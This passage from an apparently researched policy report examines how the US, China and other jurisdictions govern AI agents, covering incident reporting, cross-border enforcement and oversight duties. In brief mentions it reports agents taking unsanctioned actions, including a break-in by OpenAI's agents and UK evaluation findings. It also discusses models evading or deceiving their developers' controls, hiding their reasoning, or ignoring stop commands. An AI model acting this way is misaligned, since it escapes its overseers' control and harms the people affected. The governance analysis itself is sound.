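If the error rate is 1%, the chance of 300 clean orders in a row is about 5%, so a record of 300 gives the company reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%. For the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean orders. At the limit of 20 orders a night suggested earlier, that would take 150 nights, compared with 15 for the first 300. If reviewers notice only half the errors, the same records support only the conclusions that the rate is below 2% and 0.2%, respectively.

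The record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. A hundred nights without errors with German suppliers are weak evidence of how well the agent will handle orders in Telugu, and a new model or payment tool could change the error rate immediately. A company that followed Principle 10 strictly would reduce an agent's autonomy after each major change and let the agent earn it back, which could be expensive when developers release new models every few months.

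### What American rules ask of developers, banks and the White House's partners

California and New York have laws for companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as the model evading its developer's control. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

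SB 53 also covers agents that developers use only internally. The published framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This coverage matters because OpenAI and other developers give their internal agents a great deal of work that outsiders can't see.

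But many serious failures would fall below the law's thresholds. Without injuries or catastrophic harm, a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law places comparable duties on companies that only use an agent. If the kitchen company were American, it could let its purchasing agent run all night without any new obligation.

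Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's Act and identified three gaps in incident reporting, as discussed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). There was no way to combine related incidents that were each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. If a faulty update caused agents at 1,000 companies to lose $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but regulators might count them as 1,000 unrelated incidents that nobody had to report.

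Near misses are worth reporting because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. According to Schwab and colleagues, across ten evaluation runs the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute published its account, but a company that found something similar could often keep it private.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators updated their guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that banks use to estimate credit losses. Joshi and colleagues point out that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, though the guidance still holds each bank responsible for governing the systems it does not cover. A bank that lets an agent move customers' money must therefore govern that agent without detailed advice from regulators. Banks are already using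 agents, but regulators may have had good reason to wait, because advice written too early could lock in poor methods.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed an accord with President Trump on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before it is settled what they should check. They could still ask useful questions in the meantime, such as what share of its internal agents a company monitors. The accord covers AI companies but not the many other businesses that use agents.

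### China's rules on agents and on exporting models

China regulates AI through a series of narrower rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists measures on generative AI services, labels for AI-made content and human-like chatbots, along with official opinions on agents from May 2026. Chinese authorities usually use such opinions to set direction, while penalties come from other laws. The opinions on agents include both "standardized application" and "innovative development" in their title, so they aim to promote agents as much as to control them.

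In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

Although the draft only controls who can obtain a technology, it could indirectly affect how people supervise it. The controls would apply if the kitchen company installed a restricted Chinese model on its own servers in Ireland, but not if its agent sent requests to the same model in China. This would give companies a reason to use the model remotely. The developer could then see each request and cut off a dangerous agent, but a German or Kenyan authority would need Chinese cooperation to get the developer's records, which would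 be in China.

### When developer, deployer and victim are in different countries

Suppose the kitchen company's sales agent, which booked the oven for the hotel in Nairobi, also sends the hotel's bank details to a stranger and is still making the same mistake with other customers. Somebody needs to investigate, obtain the records and stop the agent. Authorities can normally give enforceable orders only to companies within their own territory, so each can do part of the job.

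| Authorities in | Can normally order | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The hotel to hand over its messages | The agent's log, and any direct way to stop the agent |
| Germany | The kitchen company to hand over logs or switch off the agent | The developer's copy, if the company's log is incomplete |
| United States | The model developer to hand over records or cut off access | The link between those records and the hotel's order |
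| Ireland | The cloud host to preserve data or shut down machines | Knowledge of what the agent was doing on them |
| Singapore | The freight firm to hand over its booking records | The conversation that led to the booking |

Each authority would still need legal grounds to use these practical powers. German authorities are best placed to stop the agent, but the victim is in Kenya, and a sales agent is not normally high-risk under the AI Act. Data protection or criminal law might provide grounds instead, depending on whose details the agent leaked and why. Kenya's authorities have the strongest interest in the case but the least direct control over the agent.

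Kenya's authorities could ask Germany's for help, but formal requests between countries can take months. If the hotel discovers the leak after a month, Kenya's authorities take two months to prepare a request and Germany's take another four to act on it, seven months will have passed. Even a company bound by Article 26 could lawfully have deleted its logs after six months. An early request to preserve the records could prevent this, but a foreign company might be free to ignore it.

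Stopping the agent quickly may depend on private companies. The US developer or the Irish host could switch it off in minutes, without waiting for a court. But they may not know enough to decide whether to do so, and cutting off the wrong access key could disable hundreds of harmless agents. The kitchen company can act quickly and precisely, so the hotel's best hope may be to reach someone there by phone, even at night.

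### How many countries are ready to act

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It gave the share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for each of 22 tasks, including these:

| Task | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
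| Managing agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability | About a third |
| Cross-border enforcement, resolving disputes and recognising each other's certificates | Under 30% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks, permissions and deployment | About a fifth |

Countries were much better prepared to write standards than to limit an agent's permissions or pursue a case abroad. At most seven of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for cross-border enforcement, and a cross-border request needs a capable authority in both countries. If seven were ready, only 21 of the 276 possible pairs of countries (about 8%) would meet that condition.

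The assessment is rough. It combines several tasks in one indicator, so a country could do well on certificates and badly on enforcement without the indicator showing the difference. Public documents can also make a country look better or worse prepared than it is. The World Internet Conference is based in China, and its contributors include AI companies such as Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate them.

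Schwab and colleagues examined a different group of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier AI developer. They looked at rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, model testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, and 11 had them in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

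Almost every public body that evaluated AI models in these jurisdictions lacked the power to act on its findings. If an evaluator discovered that an agent ignored stop commands in Korean, for example, it might only be able to publish a report. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. About four-fifths of the responsible authorities received their mandates before general-purpose AI was a concern. They mostly regulated banks, online platforms and other companies that used AI, so they had more power over deployers than over developers.

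This may be less of a weakness for agents than for models. The deployer chooses an agent's tools, working hours and approval gates, and a bank regulator already knows how to inspect a bank. But a deployer can't fix a model that hides its reasoning or a monitor that misses harm in certain languages. To get those problems fixed, the deployer's regulator depends on the developer, which is usually in another country.

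### Whether oversight duties improve design or move the blame

Critics argue that a legal duty to oversee can become a way to assign blame. The hiring manager has the training and authority that Article 26 requires, but also has 480 decisions waiting in the morning. If the manager approves them all and 20 applicants complain, the log will show the manager's name beside each rejection. Warning the manager about people's tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output does not reduce the number of decisions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that Article 14 anticipates this tendency but cannot prevent it.

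The best reply to this criticism is that Article 14 places its first duty on the maker. If the manager can't interpret the log, reverse a decision or stop the agent in a safe state, the maker has sold a system that people can't oversee. Such a duty could lead companies to make improvements earlier. Railway, for example, extended its deletion delay only after PocketOS had lost its database. A rule requiring reversible deletion from the start could have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, but Article 14 would not have imposed that rule, because a coding agent like the one involved would not normally be high-risk.

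Both effects are plausible, and there is little evidence yet about which will dominate, since the duties have not started. Much will depend on how investigators use the records. If they ask only who was responsible for oversight, companies will have a reason to appoint someone and leave the design as it is. Investigators could also ask what that person could see and how long they had to act. A log showing that the agent sent 480 emails before the manager woke up would then suggest that responsibility lies with the maker and the company rather than the manager. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* supports this second approach, because it holds that a record can't help prove effective oversight unless it shows that oversight was possible for the decision in question.

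The dispute over international rules is partly about whether they are worth the effort. Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks it is counterproductive for countries without leading AI developers to use domestic laws to constrain developers in the United States and China. He thinks these countries would achieve more by governing how people use AI. According to a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite, meaningful global coordination is likely only after a cross-border AI crisis, partly because private companies hold the information on what their models can do. Negotiations also take officials' time, and a deal that needs every country's consent may end up weaker than the rules some countries would have adopted alone, as happened in the talks on autonomous weapons.

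Separate national rules also create extra work. A company whose agent causes the same fault in ten countries may have to file ten reports with different forms, definitions and deadlines. Some firms will respond by meeting the strictest rules everywhere, but Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can often avoid this by selling the same model worldwide and providing the full risk documents only in Europe. Safeguards built into the model or the product are more likely to spread, since a company would save very little by maintaining a separate version without a stop button.

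Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries can close many domestic gaps before they agree on which AI abilities to prohibit. Without a treaty, a country could give its evaluators the power to demand a fix or require companies to report near misses. Authorities could also make a modest agreement to name a round-the-clock contact in each country who can order a local company to preserve its records. That would not settle which law applied to the agent in Nairobi, but it would keep the logs available until that was decided.
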